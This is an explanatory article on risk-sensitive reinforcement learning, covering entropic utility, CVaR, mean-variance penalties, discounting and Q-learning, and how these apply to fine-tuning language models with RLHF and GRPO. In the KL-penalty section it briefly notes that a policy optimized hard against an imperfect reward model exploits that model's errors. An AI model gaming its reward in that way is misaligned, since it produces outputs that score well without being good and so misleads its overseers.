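# Classical risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and what carries over to fine-tuning language models

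## What are risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and single-turn fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts its behavior to try to earn higher rewards. The standard goal is the highest average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning uses a goal that depends on the whole spread of possible rewards. Under such a goal, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with a slightly lower average can rank higher because it produces fewer very low rewards or has a better chance of a very high one. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) traces the field and its name to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson.

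Most of the theory since then concerns problems with many steps and chance events between the steps. Episodes in language model fine-tuning are often much shorter, ending once the model has written one response to a prompt and received one score. Whether a theorem about many-step problems still matters for these short episodes depends on where the randomness comes from in each setting.

### Decisions over many steps

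A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of an agent acting over time. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. The return, R, is the total reward of one episode, sometimes with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Since both the transitions and the policy can involve chance, R is a random variable, and changing the policy changes the distribution of R.

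The Bellman equation is the main tool for finding the policy with the best average return:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

Here V(s) is the best average return from state s onward, and the sum runs over possible next states s′. The equation splits a long problem into one-step problems, which one can solve from the last step back to the first, using each answer to solve the step before it. This works because an average of averages is again an average. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) note in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that most risk measures lack this property when applied to the total return. For the average, there is also always a best policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, but the best policy for a quantile or a tail average may need randomness or a memory of the past.

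### Putting a number on risk

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz introduce risk attitude with two lotteries. One pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 50 for sure. Both pay 50 on average, yet most people take the sure 50, which makes them risk-averse. A risk-seeking person takes the gamble, and a risk-neutral person has no preference.

The certainty equivalent measures how strong the attitude is. It is the sure amount that a person values as much as the gamble. To compute it, pass each outcome through a utility function u, take the average, and convert back: u⁻¹(E[u(R)]). If u is exponential, the result is the entropic objective:

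(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

A negative λ makes the objective risk-averse, and a positive λ makes it risk-seeking. For the first lottery, λ = −0.001 gives a certainty equivalent of about 32, so this person would swap the gamble for a sure 33. With λ = +0.001, the certainty equivalent is about 82. The unit of λ is one over the unit of reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten without changing λ makes the objective ten times as sensitive to risk. This is easy to forget when two training runs use differently scaled scores.

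For small λ, a Taylor expansion shows that the entropic objective is approximately the mean-variance objective, E[R] + (λ/2) Var(R). Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use the opposite sign convention, γ = −λ, so a positive γ means risk-averse.

The remaining two measures look at the bad end of the distribution. The quantile at level α, which finance calls value-at-risk, is the return that marks off the worst α fraction of outcomes. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return inside that worst fraction. Hau and colleagues define it for rewards as

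CVaR_α(R) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − R, 0)] }

Here z is a trial threshold. Outcomes below z incur a penalty proportional to their shortfall, and the best choice of z is the quantile. At α = 1 the formula gives the mean, and at α = 0 its value is defined by convention as the worst possible outcome.

Suppose a model's responses to a prompt score 0 with probability 0.1, score 1 with probability 0.6 and score 2 with probability 0.3. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 0.36. The objectives have the following values.

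| Objective | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E[R] | 1.20 |
| Entropic, λ = −1 | (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)] | 1.02 |
| Entropic, λ = +1 | (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)] | 1.37 |
| Mean-variance, λ = −1 | E[R] + (λ/2) Var(R) | 1.02 |
| Quantile, α = 0.2 | smallest z with P(R ≤ z) > α | 1.00 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | the formula above | 0.50 |

The worst fifth of outcomes consists of the 10% that score 0 and another 10% that score 1, so the CVaR is 0.5. The quantile is 1 and would still be 1 if the zeros became minus a million, because it depends only on where the tail begins, not on how bad the tail is. The entropic and mean-variance values agree to two decimals here only because λ is small. At λ = −10, the entropic value is 0.23 and the mean-variance value is −0.6, which is lower than any score the model can receive.

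*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the quantile, then also gives the formula with z. The two agree for continuous distributions but can differ a lot when outcomes tie. In the example, the "at or below" version includes all of the responses that score 1 and gives 0.86 instead of 0.5. Scores that only record right or wrong take only two values, so ties are unavoidable and the formula with z is safer for fine-tuning.

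### Fine-tuning as a single choice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to fine-tune a language model with rewards. It starts from a model that already follows instructions. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences by scoring responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model toward higher scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts this with ordinary instruction training, which works on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas RLHF tunes the response as a whole.

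*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes its training setup as a bandit environment. A bandit here is a decision problem with only one step. The environment presents a random customer prompt, the model responds, the reward model produces a reward, and the episode ends. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the fuller name, contextual bandit, with the prompt x as the context and the response y as the action.

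A response is hundreds or thousands of tokens long, so generating it can also be modelled as many steps. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a token-level MDP, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling. The reward is zero until the response is complete. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, π(y | x), so the response can be treated as a single action without losing anything, provided there is no discounting. This would not hold for a model that searches the web or converses over several turns, because replies from outside make the transitions random again.

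The score of a given response is usually fixed, because a trained reward model or a rule that checks the final answer gives the same text the same score every time. For one prompt, the return then varies only because the language model samples different responses.

"Usually" is needed because Zhao and colleagues allow random noise in the reward. Even a fixed score can be a poor estimate of quality. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores for identical responses. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance across the ten models was between 3.81 and 5.14 depending on the dataset, a standard deviation of about 2. This spread reflects uncertainty about the right score, which a training run that uses only one of the ten models does not measure.

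The last ingredient is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the reference policy π_ref. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], with y drawn from π

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new model gives more probability to responses that were unlikely under the old one. Banerjee and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing it. A policy optimized hard against an imperfect reward model ends up exploiting that model's errors, and a policy that drifts far from the old model may lose abilities that the reward does not measure. The standard objective is therefore the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where a larger β penalizes drift more strongly.

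### The Gibbs policy

This objective has an exact solution, and a short derivation. Fix a prompt and drop it from the notation. The quantity to maximize is

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and merge the logarithms. The objective becomes

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

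π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and its objective value is β log Z.

This π* is the Gibbs policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by an exponential of its score. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) states it in this notation, while Zhao and colleagues write η for 1/β.

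With the distribution from the table as the reference model and β = 1, the probabilities of scoring 0, 1 and 2 move from 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 to about 0.03, 0.41 and 0.56. The average score rises from 1.20 to 1.54, and the KL penalty is 0.16, which leaves a net value of 1.37. As β shrinks toward zero, the policy puts all its weight on the highest-scoring responses that the reference model can produce, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. It never gives probability to a response that had none under the reference model.

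The net value of 1.37 matches the table's value for the entropic objective with λ = +1. They match because β log Z is β log E[exp(r/β)], with responses drawn from the reference model, and this is the entropic objective with λ = 1/β. So the best value that ordinary fine-tuning can achieve is a risk-seeking certainty equivalent of the reference model's scores, even though its objective includes no risk measure. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) builds on this duality between entropic risk and a KL-penalized average.

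### GRPO and group sampling

Nobody can list every possible response, so in practice training only approaches the Gibbs policy by small steps. A policy gradient method samples responses, gives each an advantage (how much better it did than some baseline), and changes the model's parameters so that responses with positive advantage become more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. The older standard algorithm, PPO, gets its baseline from a second network of about the same size as the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline:

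advantage of response i = (score i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, and correct responses score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the scores provide no training signal. GRPO also clips each update to limit how much one step can change a response's probability.

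Group sizes vary. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and a KL weight of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step to train R1-Zero, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format and a KL weight of only 0.001. In theory, a weight that small barely restrains the optimum, and the Gibbs policy would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e to the power of 1000. The training run also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Such a model presumably stays near its starting point largely because training makes a limited number of small updates, which a formula for the optimum does not include.

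Group sampling is useful for risk-sensitive training because the scores of several responses to the same prompt give a partial estimate of that prompt's score distribution. A single response gives no information about the spread.

### Which distribution, and where the penalty goes

The instruction "apply CVaR to the reward" leaves two choices open, and papers that sound alike differ on them.

Risk can be measured over the responses to a single prompt (within-prompt risk) or over responses pooled from many prompts (across-prompt risk). Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, compute the entropic objective over the responses to each prompt and then take a plain average over prompts. (Their β is the risk parameter, λ here, not a KL weight.) Liu and colleagues do the same with CVaR, so both methods use within-prompt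 risk. Chaudhary and colleagues use across-prompt risk. They draw a batch of prompts, generate a response to each, and eventually train only on the responses with the lowest returns in the whole batch. Liu and colleagues describe this earlier method as using a separate CVaR for each prompt, which is not what its algorithm computes.

Computing CVaR within each prompt gives a very different objective from computing it over pooled responses. Suppose two prompts are equally common, an easy one whose responses score 8 or 10 with equal chance and a hard one whose responses score 1 or 3 with equal chance. With α = 0.5, the within-prompt CVaR is 8 for the easy prompt and 1 for the hard one, which averages to 4.5. If the responses are pooled, the worst half is every response to the hard prompt, and the CVaR is 2. Training on the pooled objective would ignore the easy prompt and raise the hard prompt's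 ordinary average, without penalizing the spread between 1 and 3. Pooling therefore mostly affects which prompts the model trains on, rather than discouraging variable scores within a prompt.

Pooling also requires scores to be comparable between prompts, which reward models do not guarantee. The InstructGPT reward model was trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves those comparisons unchanged. Results from the ten reward models of Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. On reasoning prompts, the variance across models averaged 4.71 for a response's score but 0.09 for the difference between the better and worse responses, so the models differed mainly in the absolute level of their scores. Such a shift only adds a constant to a within-prompt CVaR or entropic objective, but in a pooled batch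 it can change which prompts fall in the tail. This is less of a problem for Chaudhary and colleagues than for most, because they scored text with sentiment and toxicity classifiers, which put all texts on one scale.

The other open question is whether the KL penalty is part of the return. KL inside means subtracting the penalty from each response's score, giving r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), and then applying the risk measure to the result. KL outside means applying the risk measure to the scores and then subtracting β KL(π‖π_ref). The two are identical when the risk measure is the average, as Liu and colleagues show before they adopt the inside form for CVaR. The distinction therefore gets little attention in ordinary fine-tuning, where InstructGPT puts the penalty in the reward and GRPO puts it in the loss.

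For other risk measures, the two forms give different values. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to a bad response scoring 0 and a good one scoring 1, the new policy chooses the good one 80% of the time, and β = 1. The penalized return is 1 − log 1.6, or 0.53, for the good response and 0 − log 0.4, or 0.92, for the bad one, because the penalty is negative for responses that the new policy has made rarer. The average is 0.61 under either form. But the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.53 with KL inside, where the good response counts as the worst outcome, and −0.19 with KL outside, where the bad response does. This example does not show how much the difference changes the best policy.

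Not every method fits one of the two forms. Chaudhary and colleagues select the responses with the lowest reward-model returns, then train on them with the penalized reward. Jiang and colleagues leave the penalty out of their formula.

Three kinds of classical result could apply to this one-step problem. Results on time consistency concern whether a plan that is optimal at the start is still optimal when the problem is solved again partway through. The answer depends on whether the risk measure is static (applied once, to the total return) or nested (applied again at every step). Results on estimator bias concern whether a gradient computed from a limited number of samples is right on average, which it may not be when a group has 16 responses and the objective concerns the worst or best few of them. Results on policy behavior concern how an agent trained to avoid or seek risk acts differently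 from one trained on the average return.

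## Why did the theory begin with exponential utility?

Exponential utility came first because it adds a risk attitude to the objective and still lets one solve a long problem one step at a time. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) maximized the certainty equivalent of the total reward instead of its average. They assumed constant risk sensitivity, meaning the agent's attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much it has already earned. For problems of finite length, they used value iteration, which works backward from the last step. For problems that never end, they developed a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. This method finds the stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step) with the highest long-run certainty equivalent per step.

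### A risk attitude that ignores past winnings

Constant risk sensitivity means that if every prize in a lottery rises by the same amount, the certainty equivalent rises by that amount too. A reading note on the 1972 paper, *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), calls this the delta property and notes that only linear and exponential utility functions have it.

Square-root utility shows what goes wrong without it. A fair coin flip between 0 and 100 has an average utility of 5, so its certainty equivalent is 25. Add 100 to both prizes and the certainty equivalent becomes about 146, a rise of 121. People with this utility grow bolder as they get richer. Offered a gamble at step ten, they need to know what they earned in the first nine steps before they can decide. With exponential utility the sure amount c factors out, and past earnings become irrelevant:

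(1/λ) log E[exp(λ(R + c))] = (1/λ) log( exp(λc) E[exp(λR)] ) = c + (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

Only exponential and linear utilities have the delta property. The standard measure of risk aversion at wealth x, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also use, is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient −u″(x)/u′(x). For small gambles, this coefficient determines how far the certainty equivalent falls below the mean, so the delta property requires it to be the same at every x. If that constant is −λ, then u″ = λu′, so u′ is proportional to exp(λx) and u is exponential, or linear when λ = 0.

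Solving a problem backward requires a second property besides the delta property. Replacing a second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent must not change the value of the whole. Any certainty equivalent of the form u⁻¹(E[u(R)]), including the square-root one, has this second property, because averaging the expected utilities of the second-stage lotteries gives the expected utility of the whole. CVaR has only the delta property. Exponential utility has both, and a later theorem about return distributions shows that no other continuous objective can replace it.

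### The modified Bellman equation

Suppose there is no discounting. An action a in state s pays r(s, a) and leads to a random next state s′. Let R′ be the return from s′ onward, so that the total is r + R′. The exponential of a sum is a product, which gives

E[exp(λ(r + R′))] = exp(λr) Σ P(s′ | s, a) E[exp(λR′) | s′]

Now let V(s′) be the certainty equivalent of R′ from s′ onward. By definition, E[exp(λR′) | s′] equals exp(λV(s′)). Substituting this, taking the logarithm, dividing by λ and choosing the best action gives

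V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (1/λ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(λV(s′)) }

The right side of the equation increases with every V(s′), whether λ is positive or negative. A better plan for a later state therefore never lowers the value of the starting state, and we can find the best plan for each state separately. As λ approaches zero, the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation.

*Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the equation for finite problems, along with a version in which both sides are exponentiated, so the present and future terms multiply instead of adding. The exponential version is often more convenient because the expectation is no longer inside a logarithm, but it is easy to overlook that when λ is negative, the best action is the one with the smallest exponential.

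When the next state is certain, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and λ drops out of the equation. Appending a token to a text is a transition of this kind.

### Three agents in a two-step game

At the first step of a small game, the agent can stop and collect 0.8, or continue for no immediate reward. Continuing leads with equal probability to a dead end worth 0 or to a second choice, between a sure 2 and a fair coin flip that yields 3 or 0.

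Working backward, we begin with the choice between the coin and the sure 2. The coin's certainty equivalent is 0.64 for the risk-averse agent (λ = −1), 1.50 for the neutral agent (λ = 0) and 2.36 for the risk-seeking agent (λ = +1), so only the risk-seeking agent prefers the coin. At the first step, the risk-averse agent values continuing at −log((1 + e⁻²)/2), or 0.57, and stops. The neutral agent values it at 1 and continues. The risk-seeking agent values it at log((1 + exp(2.36))/2), or 1.75, and also continues. The certainty equivalents of the three complete plans are as follows.

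| Plan | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | **0.80** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Continue, then take the sure 2 | 0.57 | **1.00** | 1.43 |
| Continue, then flip the coin | 0.27 | 0.75 | **1.75** |

Each agent picks a different plan. The risk-seeking agent's plan earns 0.75 on average, less than it could have earned by stopping immediately. We can also compute this plan's value without working backward. Its total reward is 3 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its value is log(0.75 + 0.25e³), which is again 1.75.

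### Problems that never end

Over a long run, the certainty equivalent grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Howard and Matheson therefore maximized its growth per step, which they called the certain equivalent gain. For a fixed policy, this gain can be computed from the matrix with entries P(s′ | s) exp(λr(s, s′)). Multiplying a vector of ones by this matrix n times gives the expected value of exp(λ × total reward over n steps) from each starting state. For large n, this expectation grows like ρⁿ, where ρ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, so the gain is g = (1/λ) log ρ.

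To evaluate a policy, one solves

exp(λ(g + v(s))) = Σ P(s′ | s) exp(λ(r(s, s′) + v(s′)))

for the gain g and the relative values v, with one of the v fixed at zero. To improve the policy, one switches each state to the action with the largest (1/λ) log Σ P exp(λ(r + v(s′))). The procedure repeats both steps until no action changes.

Unlike the average, the gain depends on whether bad steps come in streaks. Suppose a machine earns 1 in a good step and 0 in a bad one, and half of its steps are good. If every step is an independent coin flip, the gain at λ = −1 is 0.38. If each step instead has a 0.9 probability of being the same as the one before, the average is still 0.5 but the gain falls to 0.10, because long bad streaks make very low totals more likely.

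### Mean plus half of λ times variance

The mean-variance approximation for small λ comes from expanding the exponential:

E[exp(λR)] ≈ 1 + λE[R] + (λ²/2) E[R²]

Since log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, the logarithm is λE[R] + (λ²/2)(E[R²] − E[R]²), up to terms in λ³. The bracket is the variance, and dividing by λ leaves

E[R] + (λ/2) Var(R)

For a Gaussian return with mean μ and variance σ², the formula μ + λσ²/2 is exact at every λ. The factor of 1/2 is easy to drop when copying the formula, and dropping it doubles the weight on the variance.

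For other distributions the next term is (λ²/6) times the third central moment, which is positive when the upper tail is longer. Because λ is squared, risk-averse and risk-seeking agents both gain from such a tail at this order, whereas a variance penalty does not distinguish between the two tails.

The expansion also shows why a very small λ is useful. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* that a stationary policy is optimal for all negative λ close enough to zero exactly when it has the highest mean, the lowest second moment among policies that tie on the mean, the highest third moment among those still tied, and so on. In their setting, slight risk aversion therefore doesn't lower the mean, and it gives a sensible way to choose among policies that are equally good under the ordinary objective.

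### Discounting makes the risk attitude drift

Much of reinforcement learning uses a discount factor γ, and here the neat structure breaks. The return is now r + γR′, so its exponential is exp(λr) exp(λγR′). The later return appears with λγ where λ stood before, and the Bellman equation needs the certainty equivalent at that new parameter:

V(s; λ) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (1/λ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(λγ V(s′; λγ)) }

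With discounting, the effective risk parameter after t steps is λγᵗ, which halves about every 14 steps at γ = 0.95. The agent eventually acts as if it were risk-neutral, because discounting shrinks later rewards and an agent with constant risk aversion is nearly neutral about small stakes. Its best action in a given state can therefore depend on the time step. Jaquette showed in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) that optimal policies exist but need not be stationary, and Chung and Sobel derived the recursion with the changing parameter in 1987.

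Bäuerle and colleagues give an example with λ = −1 and γ = 0.95. Every second step, the agent enters a lottery with a prize of 7. It can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and have a 20% chance. The best policy chooses to receive 1 in the first four lotteries and pays for the 80% chance in every later one. Its value is 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best stationary policy, which always pays.

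Bäuerle and colleagues prove that for any discount factor and any λ, there is an optimal policy that stops changing after finitely many steps, and that for λ close enough to zero, a stationary policy is optimal from the start. The first result is old, but they found parts of the original proof hard to verify and supplied another. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, by Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, turns the same idea into algorithms. Their near-optimal policies change only during the first N steps, where N grows with the logarithm of the required precision.

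None of this affects a model that writes one response and receives one undiscounted score, but it matters to anyone who takes a risk-sensitive algorithm from the literature on discounted rewards, because the algorithm may optimize a different objective from the one they intend.

### A fixed risk parameter, and what it optimizes

In 1975, Porteus proposed keeping the risk parameter fixed. In the equation above, this means replacing V(s′; λγ) with V(s′), so the same function appears on both sides. In May 2026, Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues built learning algorithms on this version in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*.

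They prove that the equation's right side is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different guesses for the values brings the guesses closer together by at least the factor γ. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and applying the right side repeatedly converges to it. They also give two algorithms that learn the solution from sampled transitions, and prove that both converge with probability one. One learns V-like values directly. Because the expectation is inside a logarithm, a single transition gives a biased estimate, so the algorithm also keeps a faster-moving estimate of that expectation. The other learns the exponential of the values, for which a single transition gives an unbiased estimate.

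The first version of the paper also equates the solution with the expected exponential utility of the discounted return, which cannot be right in general. If a fair coin flip decides whether a prize of 1 arrives two steps from now, with γ = 0.5 and λ = −4, the certainty equivalent of the discounted return is 0.095, but Porteus's equation gives 0.071 because its risk aversion does not fade. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026), an August follow-up by an overlapping team, corrects this. The two criteria can rank stationary policies differently. For problems with nonnegative rewards in which every stationary policy eventually reaches an end state, the gap between the best expected exponentials is at most K(1 − γ), where K bounds the expected time to the end.

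The choice can matter a lot, as an example from Thoppe and colleagues shows. At each step the agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or take a risk that gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of trapping it in a state where the reward is −10 forever. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent takes the risk, which is worth 0.92, compared with 0.83 for waiting one step first. With λ of about −0.11, the risk is worth −47.6 under Porteus's equation, so the agent plays safe forever. Under the equation with the changing parameter, the agent plays safe for nearly forty steps and then takes the risk at every step.

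So the fixed parameter makes the agent more cautious, which may well be what a user wants, and makes the policy simpler to store and learn. Naskar and colleagues show that the error of both algorithms shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n updates, up to logarithmic factors. In their tests on a slippery grid beside a cliff, ordinary Q-learning took the short route along the edge, while both risk-sensitive algorithms took safer routes when risk aversion was high.

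### Borkar's Q-learning

Learning algorithms for the undiscounted, long-run problem are much older. Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state and corrects it after every observed transition. Borkar's risk-sensitive version from 2002 stores the exponential of the value. Written for rewards with a negative λ, and with ε as the step size, its update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − ε) Q(s, a) + ε exp(λr(s, a)) · min over b of Q(s′, b) / Q(s₀, a₀)

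The minimum appears because, when λ is negative, a small exponential means a high reward. The pair (s₀, a₀) is an arbitrary reference. The division keeps the estimates from growing or shrinking geometrically and makes the reference entry converge to the eigenvalue ρ, which determines the gain. Borkar proved that the estimates converge with probability one.

Although the method converges in the limit, Sassone and Pang (2026) point out in *Two-timescale variational Q-learning for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains* that exponentiating the reward and dividing by an estimate can both magnify errors. With λ = −1, a single reward of −20 multiplies the target by almost 500 million. Sassone and Pang avoid both operations by learning the logarithm of Q and replacing the expectation with an optimization over probability distributions. Their version had smaller errors and less variation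 on a queueing problem, especially in short runs. The replacement relies on an identity that also connects exponential utility to the KL penalty in fine-tuning.

### The identity behind the KL penalty

Let p be any distribution over outcomes and q another one that may reweight them. For positive λ, rewriting the average under p as an average under q gives

log E_p[exp(λR)] = log E_q[exp(λR − log(q/p))] ≥ E_q[λR] − KL(q‖p)

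The inequality is Jensen's: the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It becomes an equality when the quantity inside the average is constant, which happens when q is proportional to p exp(λR). Dividing by λ yields

(1/λ) log E_p[exp(λR)] = max over q of { E_q[R] − (1/λ) KL(q‖p) }

For negative λ, the division reverses the inequality, and the right side becomes the minimum over q of E_q[R] + (1/|λ|) KL(q‖p). A risk-averse agent therefore behaves as if an opponent could replace p with a less favorable q, subject to a penalty that grows with the divergence of q from p. Sassone and Pang use this form, with p as the environment's transition probabilities. The environment doesn't actually change, and q is only a device for calculation.

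In fine-tuning, p is the reference policy and q is the model in training, so the tilt really happens. Setting λ = 1/β recovers, for each prompt, the value β log Z that the Gibbs policy achieves:

max over π of { E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) } = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)]

Zhao and colleagues state this as a lemma. The right side is the risk-seeking certainty equivalent of the reference model's scores.

By the identity, the best achievable objective depends on the spread of the reference model's scores as well as their average. Suppose one reference model always scores 0.5 on a prompt, and another scores 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both average 0.5, but at β = 1 the best achievable objective is 0.50 for the first and 0.62 for the second. At β = 0.1 it is 0.93 for the second. Spread helps because training can shift probability toward the better responses, and a smaller β penalizes that shift less. To first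 order, the benefit is the variance of the scores divided by 2β.

This does not mean that ordinary fine-tuning produces a risk-seeking model, because it still maximizes an average minus a penalty. For example, a noisy grader might always give one response a score of 1 and give another 0 or 2 with equal chance. The ordinary objective depends only on each response's average score, which is 1 for both, so the Gibbs policy multiplies both probabilities by exp(1/β). An agent that maximized the entropic objective over the noisy scores with λ = 1 would value the second response at 1.43 and prefer it.

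The certainty equivalent in the identity is also computed from the reference model's scores, before training. In the example with scores of 0 and 1 and β = 1, the trained model picks the better response 73% of the time. The entropic value of its own scores at λ = 1 is 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the reference model, but this value was not the training objective. Jiang and colleagues do apply the entropic objective to the scores of the model being trained, which changes the training objective.

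## What happens when variance is penalized instead?

Penalizing variance is an older idea than exponential utility in decision processes, and easier to explain, but it gives up the step-by-step solution. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected the rule that investors should simply maximize expected return and considered a rule that treats expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable. A common way to turn this rule into a single number is

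E[R] − c Var(R)

where a larger c means more aversion to risk. This is the earlier mean-variance objective with c = −λ/2, although most papers on the subject write λ for c. Markowitz was concerned with a single choice of portfolio. The difficulties begin when there are several choices in a row.

### The square of a mean

Take a fixed policy without discounting. Let J(s) be the average return from state s onward and M(s) the average squared return. The return is r + R′, so squaring it and averaging gives

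M(s) = r² + 2r Σ P(s′ | s) J(s′) + Σ P(s′ | s) M(s′)

This equation and the usual one for J form a linear system that one can solve directly, and the variance is then M(s) − J(s)². Sobel derived the discounted version in 1982, and *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) extended it to episodes that end.

Computing the variance of a given policy's return is easy, but finding the best policy is harder because of the J² term. The variance from state s is the average of the variances from the next states, plus the variance of their means J(s′). That last term depends on how far apart the means are, so it can't be computed from the next states' variances alone.

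For example, suppose a fair coin flip leads either to a dead end worth 0 or to a choice between a sure 2 and a gamble that gives +1 or −1 with equal chance. The sure 2 has no variance, but choosing it gives the whole game a variance of 1, while the gamble gives only 0.5. An agent with c above 2 would plan to take the gamble, even though both of its outcomes are worse than the sure 2. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) credits Sobel with showing that the equation for the variance is not monotone, meaning that lowering the variance of a later state can raise the variance at the start. This lack of monotonicity rules out policy iteration. The squared mean also makes gradients harder to estimate from samples, which is called the double-sampling problem.

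### Randomness, memory and hardness

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, analyzed how hard this is to compute for problems of finite length. They mostly studied a limit on the variance, which is importantly different from a penalty.

Under a limit on variance, randomizing can help even with only one step. Suppose action a always gives a reward of 0, action b gives a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance must not exceed 1/2. A deterministic agent has to choose a and gets 0. If an agent chooses b with probability p, its reward has mean p and variance 2p − p², so it can raise p, and with it the average reward, to about 0.29.

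A penalty gives no such reason to randomize. Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, give the variance of a policy that follows one plan with probability p and another otherwise:

p V₁ + (1 − p) V₂ + p(1 − p)(J₁ − J₂)²

The last term is never negative, so a mixture of two plans never scores higher than the better of the two when variance is penalized. In the example, the best choice is b when c is below 1 and a when c is above 1. No value of c makes the 29% mixture optimal, so a penalty cannot always replace a variance limit.

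Remembering past rewards helps too. In another of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, the agent can stop and collect 0, or continue and receive 0 or 1 with equal chance. If it continues, it then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. The total reward must have zero variance. An agent that sees only the current state has to stop, because its later choice cannot depend on the first reward. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, which guarantees a total of 1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that an agent that can randomize needs to remember only the total so far.

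Their main result is that deciding whether any policy has at least a given mean and at most a given variance is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, and whether that is possible is the open P versus NP question. The proof starts from a known NP-hard puzzle, which they call SUBSET SUM: can one split a list of positive integers into two groups with equal sums? They turn the list into a game:

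1. A fair coin flip either ends the game with a total of 0 or sends the agent through n states, one for each number.
2. At state i, the agent chooses to gain rᵢ or lose rᵢ.
3. The variance must be zero.

Half of the episodes end with 0, so the variance is zero only if the other half also end with 0. The agent's gains must then equal its losses, so its choices solve the puzzle. With 7, 3, 2 and 2, it can gain 7 and lose the rest, but no choice works with 6, 2, 1 and 1. An algorithm that could always tell whether a zero-variance policy exists could therefore solve every such puzzle.

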